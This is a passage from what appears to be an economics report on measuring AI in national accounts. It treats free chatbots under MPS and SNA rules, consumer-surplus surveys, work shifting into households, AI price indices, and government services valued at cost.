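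The matrix that the United Nations published in 1986 for converting MPS figures gives the same results. To get GDP, a statistician subtracts the material goods that the non-material sphere uses up (7 of inputs and 1 of depreciation), adds the 10 of services that households buy, and adds back the 6 of depreciation in both spheres. The total is 58 − 8 + 10 + 6 = 66. The matrix also adds free services at cost, but only those of state-financed organisations. If the state ran the free chatbot, GDP would therefore be 69.

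| Who covers the 3 | GDP | NMP |
|---|---:|---:|
| Investors, through a lower surplus | 66 | 58 |
| Paying households, through dearer subscriptions | 69 | 58 |
| Advertisers, through dearer goods | 69 | 61 |
| The state, which runs the free chatbot itself | 69 | 58 |

The table is in current prices. When subscribers or advertisers cover the cost of a free chatbot, that cost enters GDP as a higher price for another product. Unless statisticians treat the chatbot as part of that product, their price indices will record the increase as inflation, and real GDP will still be 66. The argument that other prices already include free services is therefore stronger for nominal GDP than for real GDP.

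With advertising, NMP reaches 61 because the MPS counts the cost twice, once as electricity that the AI company consumes and again in the price of the factory's goods.

NMP responds to the free service and GDP does not because the MPS counts the electricity used to provide it. If the AI company had spent the 3 on extra staff to serve free users, NMP would have stayed at 55. The result also depends on the electricity adding to total output. If the AI company had bought electricity that households would otherwise have used, NMP would have stayed at 55 and GDP would have fallen to 63.

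### Valuing free use at cost or at a market price

The United Nations lists four possible values for a platform's free services: what they cost to produce, what they are worth to households, what households think their privacy is worth, and what the platform gains from its users' attention and data. It prefers cost, partly because it is the easiest to estimate and partly because statisticians already value data that way. Heys and Rassier would count wages, purchased inputs, depreciation and a normal return on capital as costs. They think the total should be close to a market value, or at least a reasonable lower bound for it.

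Van Elp, Kuijpers and Mushkudiani at Statistics Netherlands tried a version of this in *Free services in the Netherlands* (2022), starting from occupations that they assumed produce free services. That would not work well for a chatbot, since computers do most of the work of answering. Statisticians would need to know how much of an AI company's computing goes to free users, but even the split between training and answering questions is largely a guess.

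Another method is to value free use at the price of the paid version. According to the PNC data that Illingworth cites, the vast majority of paying households pay $20 a month. Brynjolfsson and colleagues put the number of American users aged 18 to 64 at 115 million. If 2.9% of all Americans in that age group pay, there are about 6 million payers and 109 million free users. At $20 a month, the free use would be worth about $26 billion a year, while the payers spend about $1.4 billion.

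The $26 billion is probably much too high as a market value. Free users have turned down the $20 plan, and the version they use is usually more limited. Egan and colleagues also find that consumers are very sensitive to price, so many would presumably leave if the company started charging.

### Asking people what they would accept

To measure the consumer surplus from AI, Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked 2,000 American users in March 2026 whether they would give up all AI tools for one month, starting the next morning, in exchange for money. Each person received one offer, chosen at random from $1, $10, $20, $50, $100, $200 and $500. After removing unreliable answers, the economists had 1,908 responses.

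They then fitted a curve to the answers. If *p* is the offer, the probability that a user accepts it is

Pr(accept) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*α* + *β* ln *p*)).

The median valuation, the offer that half of users would accept, is e^(−*α*/*β*), or about $11 a month. The mean is $124.50 a month, calculated as the area under the curve showing the share of users who would refuse each offer from $0 to $500. Multiplying the mean by 115 million users and twelve months gives a surplus of $172 billion a year.

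Someone considering the offer will take into account that giving up a paid subscription also saves its price. The answers therefore measure what users gain beyond what they pay.

| | Users, millions | Mean value per month | Surplus per year |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2024 | 82.3 | $98.00 | $97 billion |
| July 2025 | 98.8 | $98.00 | $116 billion |
| March 2026 | 115.3 | $124.50 | $172 billion |
| July 2026 | over 122 | slightly lower than in March | $183 billion |

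The 2024 figure comes from slides by Collis, and the latest one from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*. The lab reports that the value per user fell slightly between March and July 2026, so a total of $183 billion implies more than 122 million users. Between July 2025 and March 2026, by contrast, higher value per user accounts for $31 billion of the $56 billion increase and new users account for $19 billion. The remaining $5 billion or so comes from the interaction of the two.

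The mean depends heavily on the roughly 12% of users who refused even $500. Counted at $500 each, they contribute $60 of the $124.50. The economists call the $500 limit conservative, but the estimates also depend heavily on it. The fitted curve falls so slowly that the mean would be infinite without a limit, and extending the curve to $1,000 would raise the mean to about $200 and the total to about $280 billion. The median is less sensitive to such extremes, but it was also unstable, rising to about $11 from $3.39 or $2.27 in July 2025 (the paper gives both figures).

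Nobody in the survey had to give up AI, and people may respond differently to a hypothetical question than to a real offer. They also tend to demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it. In the survey behind Collis's slides, 42% of users would have refused $20 to go without AI for a month, but only about 5% pay for it. The comparison is not entirely fair, because a free version is available.

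Adding the whole $172 billion to GDP would also count some of the benefit twice, because some people use free AI for work. If a free chatbot helps an accountant serve more clients, the extra fees are already in GDP. In the March survey, 48.6% of users used AI for work, and they valued it more than those who didn't.

These surveys supply figures for GDP-B (the B stands for benefits), a measure proposed by Brynjolfsson, Collis and others. It is meant to capture how much consumers gain from goods and services as well as what they pay. The theory goes back to John Hicks, who in 1940 suggested treating a new product as if it had always existed, but at a price so high that nobody bought it. Its arrival then counts as a fall in price, which economists can use to calculate the benefit. They usually estimate the starting price from sales at different prices. Reinsdorf and Ribarsky point out that this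 is impossible for a product that has always been free, a problem the surveys avoid.

### What the 2025 SNA recommends

The 2025 SNA does not change how GDP treats free products. Statisticians are to assume that the prices of other products already cover the free ones that businesses supply, for the reasons Reinsdorf and Ribarsky give. Free products from non-profit organisations that serve households, such as some public wikis, are to enter GDP at cost, which can be small because it excludes volunteers' work.

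For price indices, the guidance distinguishes between free products that replace something people used to buy and those that do not. Suppose a household spends $100 a month, including $10 on a grammar checker, and the checker becomes free. The same products now cost $90, so statisticians can record a 10% fall in prices and no fall in real consumption. If a chatbot does something that no earlier product did, statisticians have no earlier price to compare with. The United Nations considers the assumptions needed to value such a product too hard to justify in the main accounts.

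It encourages countries to measure free services in an extended account instead. In this account, a household that gets $20 of free services from a platform lets the platform collect its data in exchange. The platform's output rises by $20, and the platform pays the household $20 of imputed rent for access to the data. The household's income and consumption both rise by $20, so its saving does not change.

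In Heys and Rassier's example, this treatment would raise the total from $510 to $530. It counts the free services twice, since the platform also uses them to produce advertising, but the United Nations accepts this in a measure separate from GDP. Heys and Rassier's simplest option avoids the double count by splitting the household's $300 into $280 for the advertised product and $20 for the free services. The total stays at $510, but the free services are shown separately. Heys and Rassier prefer a fuller version that also counts the data that platforms collect and the content that users create.

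The extended account is designed for platforms that make their money from advertising and users' data. It fits a chatbot that shows advertisements, but it is less clear how to treat one funded by investors. Statistical offices differ in how much they want such an account. In replies to a United Nations consultation, Vietnam's office rated the subject highly relevant, while Finland's saw no strong demand and said it would not be a first priority.

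### Is consumer surplus output?

The main objection to adding surplus to GDP is that people get surplus from nearly everything they buy. Someone who would pay $10 for a $3 loaf of bread gets $7 of surplus, and nobody concludes that statisticians have under-counted the bakery's output. If statisticians added $172 billion of surplus for AI and nothing for bread or water, AI would look far too important. Wolfers notes that each statistic is used to answer a particular question, and GDP is used to measure market activity.

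Supporters of GDP-B can reply that bread has a price and free AI does not. Real GDP rises when people buy twice as many loaves, even though it never includes the full benefit of each loaf, but it may not change when people ask a free chatbot twice as many questions. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that GDP falls far short of what people gain from AI because most users pay little or nothing for it.

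The reply is a good argument for recording how much people use free AI. But it only justifies valuing each answer at something like a price, as the cost method does, and not at the most users would pay. GDP counts bread at its price, even when buyers would have paid more. In the factory example, a cost-based value adds 3 to GDP however much users enjoy the answers.

GDP-B makes more sense as a separate measure of welfare that covers bread as well as chatbots. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab has also asked people about everyday products, but adding up the results would be difficult. People who would accept a small sum to give up coffee might want much more if they also had to give up tea, so the answers for each product do not add up to the value of having them all.

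### A kind of work or a missing payment

The MPS left out health care whether or not patients paid for it, whereas a free chatbot can go uncounted under the SNA because there is no transaction from which to value it. If the company starts charging $20 a month, the $20 counts toward GDP, even if the service stays the same.

The SNA's treatment of a free service also depends on who produces it. If a government ran a free chatbot, statisticians would count it at cost, as they do free clinics, including those whose value Cuba disputed. If a company runs the same chatbot with investors' money, the answers it gives users add nothing to GDP. This is inconsistent, but it does not depend on the kind of work.

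Governments had to adopt a different accounting system to end the omission under the MPS. For free AI, a change in how companies earn money could be enough to correct nominal GDP. If investors stop covering the losses, AI companies will have to charge users, sell advertising or stop offering free access. In the factory example, charging or advertising would add the missing 3 to GDP at current prices, and ending free access would leave no free use to count.

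## Work that moves from paid services to the household

When a family prepares its own tax return with a paid chatbot, GDP includes the price of the chatbot but nothing for the family's work. Under the System of National Accounts (SNA), that work counts as production in principle, but statisticians exclude it by rule. Of the rules in the present accounts, this one most resembles the exclusion of services under the Material Product System (MPS).

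### Which household work is production

The third-party test counts work as production if the household could pay someone else to do it. In *Do-it-yourself digital* (2019), Coyle traces the test to the economist Margaret Reid, writing in 1934. Exercise fails the test because, as the United Nations puts it, "Paying someone else to take exercise is no way to keep fit."

Under the test, a parent who explains fractions to a child is producing a service, because a tutor could do the same. The child's learning, however, is not production, because nobody can learn on another person's behalf. When a chatbot explains fractions to a child, only the explaining therefore counts as production, since it replaces work that a parent or tutor would do.

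Most household work is left out of GDP even when it passes the test. Besides the practical reasons given earlier, the United Nations gives a policy reason for leaving it out. Changes in the amount of housework do not affect a country's tax revenue or exchange rate, so adding it to GDP would make the accounts less useful to the people who manage them.

Coyle finds the claim that housework has little effect on the rest of the economy hard to reconcile with history, because families have been moving childcare and cooking into the market since the 1950s. Moving work from the market to the household also affects the rest of the economy. For example, when a family stops paying a tax preparer, the preparer's taxable income falls.

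By convention, the SNA also excludes software and similar products that households make for themselves. A person who uses a chatbot to write a budgeting program for the family therefore adds nothing to GDP, whereas software that a company writes for itself counts as investment.

### How far the likeness to the MPS goes

The SNA and the MPS each exclude a whole class of services by definition, and the amounts are comparable. Coyle cites official estimates that unpaid household services and volunteering in Britain were worth £1,019 billion in 2014, compared with £1,817 billion of production inside the SNA boundary. The SNA therefore left out 36% of the combined total. MPS rules removed 26% of Canada's net domestic product.

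That comparison is rough, because the British figures include depreciation and depend on the price statisticians choose for unpaid work. They valued childcare for children under five at £4.06 an hour. Even so, unpaid childcare came to £321 billion, well above the £177 billion of imputed rent on owner-occupied homes, which GDP does include.

The MPS and the SNA both leave out some services, but for different reasons. The SNA counts a lesson taught by a paid tutor but not one taught by a parent, whereas the MPS counted neither in national income. GDP therefore changes when work moves between the market and the home. The MPS almost entirely avoided this error, though it understated the level of services far more than GDP does.

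### A $200 tax return

Suppose a family that used to pay a tax preparer $200 a year now does its own return with a $20 AI subscription bought for the purpose. Both businesses are domestic and buy nothing from other firms. Recorded spending on the task falls by $180, although the return still gets done.

If the family saves the $180 and the preparer finds no other work, GDP falls by $180. If the family instead spends the money on restaurant meals, GDP at current prices is unchanged. The family now has both the tax return and the meals, whereas before it had only the return, but GDP does not count this gain.

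Real GDP could include that gain if statisticians treated the subscription as a cheaper version of the same service. The price of a return would then have fallen by 90%, and the $20 would count as $200 at the old prices. A price index that follows preparers' fees would show no change, because those fees have not changed.

A 90% fall is too large, though, because the family now does some of the work. Suppose the family spends four hours on the return and could hire someone to do its share for $12 an hour. The family then supplies $48 of the old $200 service, and the AI supplies $152.

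| Change in GDP | Family saves the $180 | Family spends the $180 |
|---|---:|---:|
| At current prices | −$180 | $0 |
| Real, with no price fall recorded | −$180 | $0 |
| Real, with the whole switch treated as a price fall | $0 | +$180 |
| Real, allowing for the family's own work | −$48 | +$132 |

The losses in the first column should mostly be temporary, since savings usually finance someone else's spending and most preparers would eventually find other work. The missed gain in the second column is the more lasting problem for the economy as a whole.

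### Technology that saves output

Hulten and Nakamura (2017), in *Accounting for Growth in the Age of the Internet*, call this kind of gain "output-saving" technical change, which lets consumers get the same benefit from fewer purchases. They add it to the resource-saving change that economists usually have in mind, as when better software lets a tax preparer finish more returns in a day.

They write a household's well-being as

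*U*(*g*(*Q*)),

where *Q* is what the household buys and *g* is its "consumption technology", the way it turns purchases into something it wants. Ordinary progress increases *Q*. Output-saving progress improves *g*, so well-being can rise while *Q* stays the same or falls. In the growth formula that VoxEU published, this adds a term to the usual ones:

growth in living standards = output-saving change + resource-saving change + growth from added labour and capital.

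GDP growth includes only the last two terms. Hulten and Nakamura therefore propose an "expanded GDP", which adds what consumers would be willing to pay for output-saving innovations. The family in the example saves $180 and gives up time worth $48, so it would pay up to $132 a year on top of the subscription to keep the arrangement.

This is consumer surplus again, with the same difficulties. Hulten and Nakamura say that their paper is mainly theory and does not settle how much growth GDP misses. Their function *g* also does not include the family's four hours.

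Time is central to Coyle's argument, which builds on a 1965 paper by the economist Gary Becker. Becker argued that the full cost of anything includes the time it takes, and used shaving as an example. Once men could buy safety and electric razors, they shaved at home and saved the time spent walking to the barbershop and queuing, while barbers turned to cutting hair. Shaving became much more efficient, but the measured productivity of barbershops did not improve.

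Coyle thinks the internet also moved work from travel agents and banks to households. The number of British bank branches fell by 34% after 2003, and the share of adults who banked online rose from 30% to 63% between 2007 and 2017. Measured productivity in British finance also fell by about 18% after 2008, but the financial crisis is a more obvious explanation. Coyle uses a simple model to show that market output could fall substantially as home production becomes a closer substitute for it. She warns against treating the result as an estimate, because nobody had collected the necessary data on household time.

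In September 2026, Coyle and colleagues applied the argument to AI. They point out that an innovation can seem to reduce productivity if it moves work into the home, where statisticians do not measure it properly. They also think more work could now move there. Eight categories of service that households could provide for themselves, including childcare, home health care and food services, grew from about 11% of American jobs outside farming in 1990 to 15.7% in 2025.

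Those jobs are a poor guide to what chatbots can replace, since someone has to be physically present to look after a toddler. Coyle and colleagues themselves show that people use Google's Gemini chatbot heavily for education, dealing with services and household management, and much less for cooking and housework. Their smaller examples, such as coaching, interior design and filling in government forms, seem easier for chatbots to replace. Coyle and Poquiz add medical triage and legal services, where they say recorded output could fall even if the results were as good or better. They expect total output to recover eventually.

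### What people do with chatbots at home

Most chatbot use is unrelated to work. Invezz's *ChatGPT is now used more for personal tasks than work, study finds* (2025) reports on a study of 1.5 million ChatGPT conversations, in which 73% of messages in June 2025 were unrelated to work, up from 53% a year earlier. A more recent paper, *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026), cites an OpenAI figure of 62.7% worldwide. *Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0* (Iscenko, Strand and colleagues, 2026) reports a share of over 86% for Google's chatbots, based on a sample taken in April 2026.

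Much of this use could not replace a paid service. In Google's data, leisure accounts for 26.4% of conversations and education for 20.7%. Household activities, shopping, and professional and personal care services together make up 21%. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (Daepp and Slaughter, 2026) comes closer to the third-party test because it has a category for household tasks that people could pay someone to do. Daepp and Slaughter classified 686,722 conversations from 2024 with Microsoft's free Copilot chatbot. Those household tasks and personal care together were the main use for fewer than 10% of users.

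The most suggestive evidence of substitution concerns paperwork. Iscenko and colleagues compared the topics of Americans' AI conversations with how Americans spend their time, and found that government services and civic obligations took up almost twenty times as large a share of non-work conversations as of non-work time. About half of the conversations about medical, legal, financial and government matters took place outside office hours. But Google cannot see what users did next. Someone who asks about a lease at midnight may be avoiding a lawyer's fee, preparing to see a lawyer, or merely curious.

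*The Household Impact of Generative AI* (Blank, Schubert and Zhang, 2026) uses browsing records from more than 200,000 American households between 2021 and 2024 to study what changes when a household starts using AI. Because households that adopt ChatGPT may differ from others, the economists used browsing from before its release to predict who would find it useful, and based their estimates on that prediction. Adoption did not change the time spent on productive tasks online, but it increased leisure browsing by about 150 log points, which means multiplying it by roughly four and a half.

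One study concludes that ChatGPT made productive online tasks 76% to 176% more efficient. This figure comes from a model of how households divide their time, because the data do not show what the households got done. The data cover home computers but not phones. The browsing that ChatGPT displaced was concentrated in categories such as search and news, much of which was already free, so replacing it with free answers does not reduce household spending.

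### Replacing a service or adding to one

AI at home lowers GDP only when it replaces something the household used to buy. The table covers the case where the household changes no other spending and the AI company buys no inputs.

| What the household does with AI | Change in GDP, $20 subscription | Change in GDP, free chatbot |
|---|---:|---:|
| Replaces a $200 tax preparer | −$180 | −$200 |
| Speeds up a return that it always did itself | +$20 | $0 |
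| Organises its records for an accountant whom it still pays | +$20 | $0 |
| Gets advice that it would never have bought | +$20 | $0 |

Tax returns are an unusually good way to see how common replacement is, because the American tax agency, the IRS, counts returns filed by professionals separately from those taxpayers file themselves. Its *2026 Filing season statistics* (2026) show that by 10 April, professionals had filed 61.4 million electronic returns, 2.3% fewer than a year earlier. Taxpayers had filed 50.8 million themselves, down 0.6%. The professionals' share fell from 55.1% to 54.7%.

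If the share of returns filed by professionals had not changed, they would have filed about 470,000 more. At $200 each, the lost fees come to less than $100 million, in an economy of roughly $30 trillion. AI may not have caused even this small shift, and the count stops a few days before the filing deadline. The count would have shown a mass departure from tax preparers, but it would miss people who moved from tax software to a chatbot, because they filed for themselves both before and after the switch.

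Surveys also suggest that people were trying AI without giving up professional help. MoneyLion's *How AI Is Changing the Way Americans File Taxes* (2026) reports a survey by the software company Qlik in which 11% of filers used a chatbot. The Journal of Accountancy's *AI loses ground to pros* (2026) reports another survey in which 37% of taxpayers said they would consider trusting AI over a professional, a smaller share than in 2025. Entrepreneur's *If You Plan to Use ChatGPT or Claude to File Your Taxes* describes a man who had AI help with a spreadsheet of his records and then sent the spreadsheet to his accountant.

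Counting chatbot conversations used for translation, tutoring and legal advice would exaggerate the loss to paid services. A tourist who translates a menu with a chatbot would not otherwise have hired an interpreter, and many students who ask one for help never had a tutor.

### Valuing the work by the hour

Statisticians often value such work in a household satellite account by multiplying the hours people spend on it by the wage of someone they could hire. This method suits AI badly. In the tax example, four hours at $12 an hour count as $48 of household production. If a better model cuts the job to one hour, the figure drops to $12, although the family has the same return and three more free hours. Coyle and Poquiz warn that valuing household production by labour fails when AI does more of the work, as does Brookings.

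Britain's statisticians have also used an output method, which values household work at the market price of what it produces. If someone uses a $20 subscription to prepare a tax return that would cost $200 to buy, the method counts $180 of household production, however long the work takes. That equals the fall in market spending, so the account would show that the work had moved to the household rather than disappeared.

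Iscenko and colleagues estimate the value of the household time AI could save. Americans spend about 17.8 hours a week on productive household tasks, which the Bureau of Economic Analysis values at a replacement wage of $12.02 an hour. If AI saved 0.5% of those hours, the time saved would be worth $14.9 billion a year, or 0.05% of American GDP. If it saved 5%, the time would be worth about $149 billion, or 0.5% of GDP. The 0.5% and 5% savings rates are assumptions, since nobody has measured how much time AI saves across all household work. Most of the saving would also come from work that was already unpaid, so it would not mean that activity counted in GDP had moved into the home.

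Wages and past fees are of little use for valuing help that nobody would have bought. *LifeVal* (2026), a test of how well AI models handle personal tasks, found that many of these tasks had no comparable market wage. It instead asked 3,837 people what they would be willing to pay for help, which measures what the help is worth to its users rather than what it would add to output at a market price.

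## AI prices, quality and services valued at cost

Statisticians can find out how much a household or firm spent on AI, but they need a price index to work out how much AI it got for the money. Real GDP depends on that index, and so do the productivity figures that economists check for signs of AI's effects.

### From spending to volume

Statisticians divide the growth in spending by the change in price to get the growth in volume. If spending doubles while the price halves, volume is 2 ÷ 0.5, or four times what it was. If the price index leaves out the fall, measured volume only doubles.

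The price has to be for the same product in both years, which is difficult when the product keeps improving. For computers, statisticians use hedonic adjustment, which treats a product as a bundle of characteristics, such as speed and memory, and adjusts the price for changes in them. Conversable Economist's *Is GDP Failing to Capture AI* (2026) gives an example from the American consumer price index, in which a computer with the features of a standard 2005 model cost three quarters less by 2018, a fall of about 10% a year. Korinek and McKelvey write that statistical agencies make such adjustments cautiously, and that even in fast-moving technologies a fall of 20% to 30% a year is an outlier.

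No official price index covers AI alone. The closest American index is for software, and it fell by 1.8% a year from 2007 to 2022, according to Fleming (2024). The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) builds it largely from licence prices and programmers' wages, with an adjustment for productivity. The economists David Byrne and Carol Corrado think software prices fell faster, for example by 4.1% a year between 2008 and 2014.

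### How AI output grows by over 2,000% a year

Korinek and McKelvey built their own price index from data that Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues had collected for *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (2025). The data come from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to many companies' models, and give the lowest price for processing a million tokens in each performance tier. Korinek and McKelvey compare these prices from one month to the next. They include a new tier only from the month after it appears, so that the arrival of an expensive new model does not look like a price rise.

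The lowest price per token for a given level of performance fell by about 97% a year, so each year a dollar bought about 35 times as many tokens. But models' answers to benchmark questions also became about 2.2 times longer each year. A dollar therefore bought only about 16 times as many answers (35 divided by 2.2), which is the 94% annual fall in price per answer mentioned earlier.

American spending on AI computing grew by a factor of 2.4 in 2025. If spending on inference (answering questions with a finished model) grew at the same rate, its volume grew by a factor of 2.4 × 16, or about 39. For training, Korinek and McKelvey start from computing capacity, which slightly more than tripled. Better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result by about two thirds, so training output grew almost ninefold. The average of the two growth rates, 3,754% for inference and 788% for training,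 is 2,271%.

A plain average depends on Korinek and McKelvey's assumption that companies split their computing evenly between training and inference, and it values both at the first year's prices. The BEA's usual formula, the Fisher index, gives equal weight to both years' prices. By the second year, inference had become much cheaper relative to training. The table shows growth in 2025 recalculated for three splits of computing between training and inference, assuming that each split stayed constant during the year.

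| Share of computing used for inference | Growth, plain average | Growth, Fisher index |
|---|---:|---:|
| 70% | 2,864% | 2,289% |
| 50% | 2,271% | 1,750% |
| 30% | 1,678% | 1,333% |

The choice of formula affects the estimate about as much as the division of computing does. Neither brings growth close to the 142% rise in spending, so the estimate depends mainly on the two quality adjustments.

The calculation for inference also assumes that AI companies' profit margins were stable, because Korinek and McKelvey divide spending on computing by the price at which the companies sell answers. If margins shrank, sales grew by less than computing costs, and the estimate of volume is too high. Korinek and McKelvey think margins were fairly stable but admit they have little information about them.

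### What buyers pay and what they value

Most buyers do not choose the cheapest model. Nagle and Yue (2025) found that about 80% of the tokens on OpenRouter went to closed models, which cost six times as much on average as open ones, though OpenRouter handles just under 1% of the market. Big customers may not pay the listed prices, which is one reason Soto and colleagues decided not to publish a series of token prices.

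A gap between the lowest price and the average price distorts measured growth only if the two fall at different rates. This happens when a cheap rival enters and few customers switch. Suppose a model costs $10 and a rival with the same benchmark score enters at $1. The lowest price falls by 90%, but if 80% of purchases stay with the first model, the average price falls by only 18%, to $8.20. Those customers may be slow to switch, or the first model may be better in ways the benchmark does not test.

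In a November 2025 talk at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, Fradkin reported that the average price of the tokens people used had stayed fairly flat, even as the price of a given level of intelligence fell. A later journal article by Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis puts that fall at roughly a thousandfold. The two findings are consistent if firms keep moving to better models. According to a passage from the article included in asator's *LLMs werden radikal billiger*, firms do keep moving, and the median intelligence score of the models in use, weighted by tokens, rose from 0.30 to 0.44 during 2025.

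If a firm has compared the newest model with last year's quality and pays $100 for the former when it could buy the latter for $6, the improvement must be worth at least $94 to it. This is a good argument for counting much of the improvement as volume. But many firms may not have made the comparison. Demirer and colleagues found that most firms concentrate their use on a single model.

They also estimated that a 10% cut in price raises use by slightly more than 10%, at least in the short run. When demand responds this way, total spending barely changes as the price falls. Nominal figures then show almost none of the extra volume, so measuring it depends on the price index.

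Benchmark scores are a weak basis for that index. Soto and colleagues point out that a model can score well without being able to complete real tasks at work. Conversable Economist adds that extra capability may be worth less and less to users once a model is good enough for their needs. Korinek and McKelvey note that people also use powerful models for simple tasks. A narrower weakness is that their prices are for the text a user sends, while their correction for length is for the text the model returns. The calculation works only if both kinds of text became cheaper at the same rate.

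### Capacity and output

Adjusted with the price indices to 2023 prices, AI GDP, Korinek and McKelvey's measure of the AI sector's own contribution, rose from $42 billion in 2023 to $31.2 trillion in 2025, about as much as the whole American economy produced. Nobody would have bought that much AI at 2023 prices. The figure comes from a chained index, the kind that would have reduced the exaggeration in Soviet statistics, but even a chained index only measures growth and can't show how much customers would have paid.

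*Measuring the AI Economy Before GDP Can See It*, a review of Korinek and McKelvey's paper, argues that growth of 2,000% to 2,600% signals productive capacity and should not be read as growth in GDP or welfare. It proposes publishing such estimates in a satellite account, with a range around each one. Korinek and McKelvey similarly describe their numbers as the potential for economic impact. They add that growth would still be extraordinary if they had somewhat overstated the gains in quality.

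The capacity reading seems right for training in particular. Multiplying computing power by the efficiency of algorithms measures the input to a model, so a laboratory that used nine times as much of that input on a model that failed would still show ninefold growth. The standard accounts also count failed research as investment, but they do not count improvements in algorithms as growth in that investment.

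Inference is closer to real output, because a user asked for each answer. Another group of economists gets a far smaller figure for how much the answers have improved. In *Is Software Eating the World?*, Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026) tracked the listed prices of leading models at launch, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to March 2026. The average of the input and output price fell from $45 to $21 per million tokens. After dividing each price by the model's score on an Epoch AI capability index, they estimate that the price of constant capability fell by 38.5% a year. Haskel (2026), one of the co-authors, puts the fall at 30% in a summary, *Our AI work*.

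| Price index | Annual change in price | Growth in volume if spending grows 2.4 times |
|---|---:|---:|
| No change in price | 0% | 2.4 times |
| BEA software index, 2007–2022 average | −1.8% | 2.5 times |
| Listed token prices of leading models | −24.5% | 3.2 times |
| The same, adjusted for capability | −38.5% | 3.9 times |
| Cheapest model at a given performance, adjusted for length | −94% | 39 times |

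Much of the tenfold difference between the last two rows comes from what each index tracks. Bontadini and colleagues track the price of the best models, which companies keep replacing with better ones at similar prices. They left out DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model that cost $1.37 per million tokens in January 2025, because they saw its price as a deliberate attempt to break into the market. Such a price has a large effect on an index of the cheapest model in each tier.

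The smaller estimate rests on only 19 model releases, and its margin of error runs from a fall of 14% a year to one of 56%. Dividing by the capability score is also questionable, because the scale is arbitrary. Scoring 150 rather than 130 does not make a model 15% more useful. Adding 100 to every score would leave the gaps between models unchanged but make the adjusted price fall more slowly.

Bontadini and colleagues call their index a proof of concept. To turn it into an official index, statistical agencies would have to agree on a benchmark with the private organisations that maintain benchmarks. The agencies could avoid this by pricing a typical large customer's monthly bill, as international guidance on cloud computing recommends, but they would still have to decide how much the service had improved.

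AI features inside existing software need a different method. Bontadini and colleagues suggest comparing the price of Microsoft 365 with and without its AI assistant, Copilot, but note that this would miss improvements to Copilot. Corrado (2025), in *Review of "Making AI Count"*, thinks hedonic adjustment could be used, because many versions of such software are sold with different features. She and her co-authors think it would work less well for the leading models, because their progress comes in jumps and no list of characteristics stays relevant for long.

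### Who buys the AI

An error in measuring the price of AI can leave real GDP unchanged. Suppose an AI company sells $100 of services to a law firm, which sells $400 of legal advice to households, and neither buys anything else. The next year the dollar amounts are the same, but each dollar buys twice as much AI. Statisticians calculate the law firm's real value added by adjusting its sales and purchases for inflation separately, then subtracting the purchases from the sales.

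| Real value added, at first-year prices | Index registers the price fall | Index misses it |
|---|---:|---:|
| AI company | $200 | $100 |
| Law firm | $200 | $300 |
| GDP | $400 | $400 |

The faulty index understates the AI company's real output by $100 and overstates the law firm's by the same amount. Measured productivity is therefore too low in the AI industry and too high in the legal industry, but households get the same amount of legal advice in both columns.

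When the buyer is a final user, nothing offsets the error. The next table shows how far off real GDP is when the price index misses the same improvement in $100 of AI.

| Who buys the $100 of AI | AI made at home | AI made abroad |
|---|---:|---:|
| A household | −$100 | $0 |
| A firm, as investment | −$100 | $0 |
| A firm, as an input | $0 | +$100 |
| A foreign customer | −$100 | – |

The positive entry is for a country whose firms import AI. Its statisticians underestimate the volume of imports, so they subtract too little when calculating real GDP and overstate it. In a country such as Britain, whose firms buy American models, a poor price index for AI could therefore make growth look faster than it was.

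Sales figures suggest that most AI falls in the row for firms' inputs. Bontadini and colleagues estimate that AI software and services earned about $72 billion worldwide in 2025. Only $19 billion came from finished applications, which households, governments and businesses all buy. The rest came from model access, developers' tools and cloud computing, which are sold almost entirely to businesses. Part of that spending is arguably investment, in which case an error in its price would affect GDP.

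The law firm example also assumes that statisticians measure the price of legal advice correctly. If AI improves the advice but the fee stays the same, and statisticians miss the improvement, measured household consumption and GDP will be too low. Korinek and McKelvey's upper bound for the missing growth depends on quality gains in AI passing straight through to final buyers in this way. Falling prices can also cause errors because, as Soto and colleagues note, statisticians often infer the output of services from revenue. If translators use AI to halve their fees and translate as many documents as before, their revenue halves, and without a good price index for translation, their measured output will halve too.

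### Prices in industries that use AI

There is some evidence that official price indices register cheaper output from industries that use AI. In *Early Evidence on the Relationship Between AI, Costs, and Prices*, the BEA economists Highfill and Samuels (2026) compared the quarter of American industries that used AI most with other industries. They found that prices in the high-use group rose about two percentage points a year more slowly in 2022 and 2023, after allowing for earlier differences. Labour's share of costs in these industries also fell. The price results were broadly similar when they selected the industries that had used AI most in 2018.

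Highfill and Samuels do not claim that AI caused the difference, and there are reasons for caution. The figures end in 2023, when few firms used generative AI. Inflation was high in both years and hit some industries much harder than others. They also gave every industry the same weight, regardless of size.

Their study measures the prices of what AI-using industries sell, but not the price of AI itself. They call it crucial to develop figures for each industry's spending on AI and price indices that hold AI's quality constant, neither of which the BEA had as of April 2026.

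### Services valued by their inputs

Price indices help little with government services that statisticians value at cost. If statisticians adjust that cost for changes in wages and other input prices, real output equals the volume of inputs, so measured productivity can never rise. This is the case for the clinics in China's historical GDP.

AI makes the problem worse because it can reduce the inputs. Suppose a benefits office with ten clerks handles 10,000 claims a year. It buys an AI tool that does the work of four clerks, and it still handles 10,000 claims a year. Wages and prices do not change.

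| Benefits office, thousands of dollars | Before | After |
|---|---:|---:|
| Wages | 500 | 300 |
| AI services | 0 | 50 |
| Other purchases | 100 | 100 |
| Output valued at cost | 600 | 450 |
| Real output, measured by inputs | 600 | 450 |
| Real output, measured by claims | 600 | 600 |

The office's output, measured by its inputs, falls by a quarter, although every claimant gets the same service. GDP falls by $150,000, because the clerks' wages fall by $200,000 and the AI company adds $50,000 (if it is domestic and buys no inputs). As in the example of the family that stopped paying a tax preparer, most of that loss should disappear once the clerks find new work. The accounts will then include that work but still understate the benefits service.

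Each clerk the office replaces with AI brings the System of National Accounts (SNA) closer to the Material Product System (MPS), which left out the clerks' work altogether. If AI did all the work, the SNA would value the office's output at little more than the cost of the things it bought. Most of the service's value would then be missing from the figures, even though no rule excluded it.

Corrado argues that productivity statistics will capture the cost savings from AI, as they did for earlier technologies. This argument is reasonable for businesses, because statisticians can compare a business's sales with its costs. It does not hold for services valued at cost, because statisticians define the output of these services as equal to their costs.

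### Software that a company writes for itself

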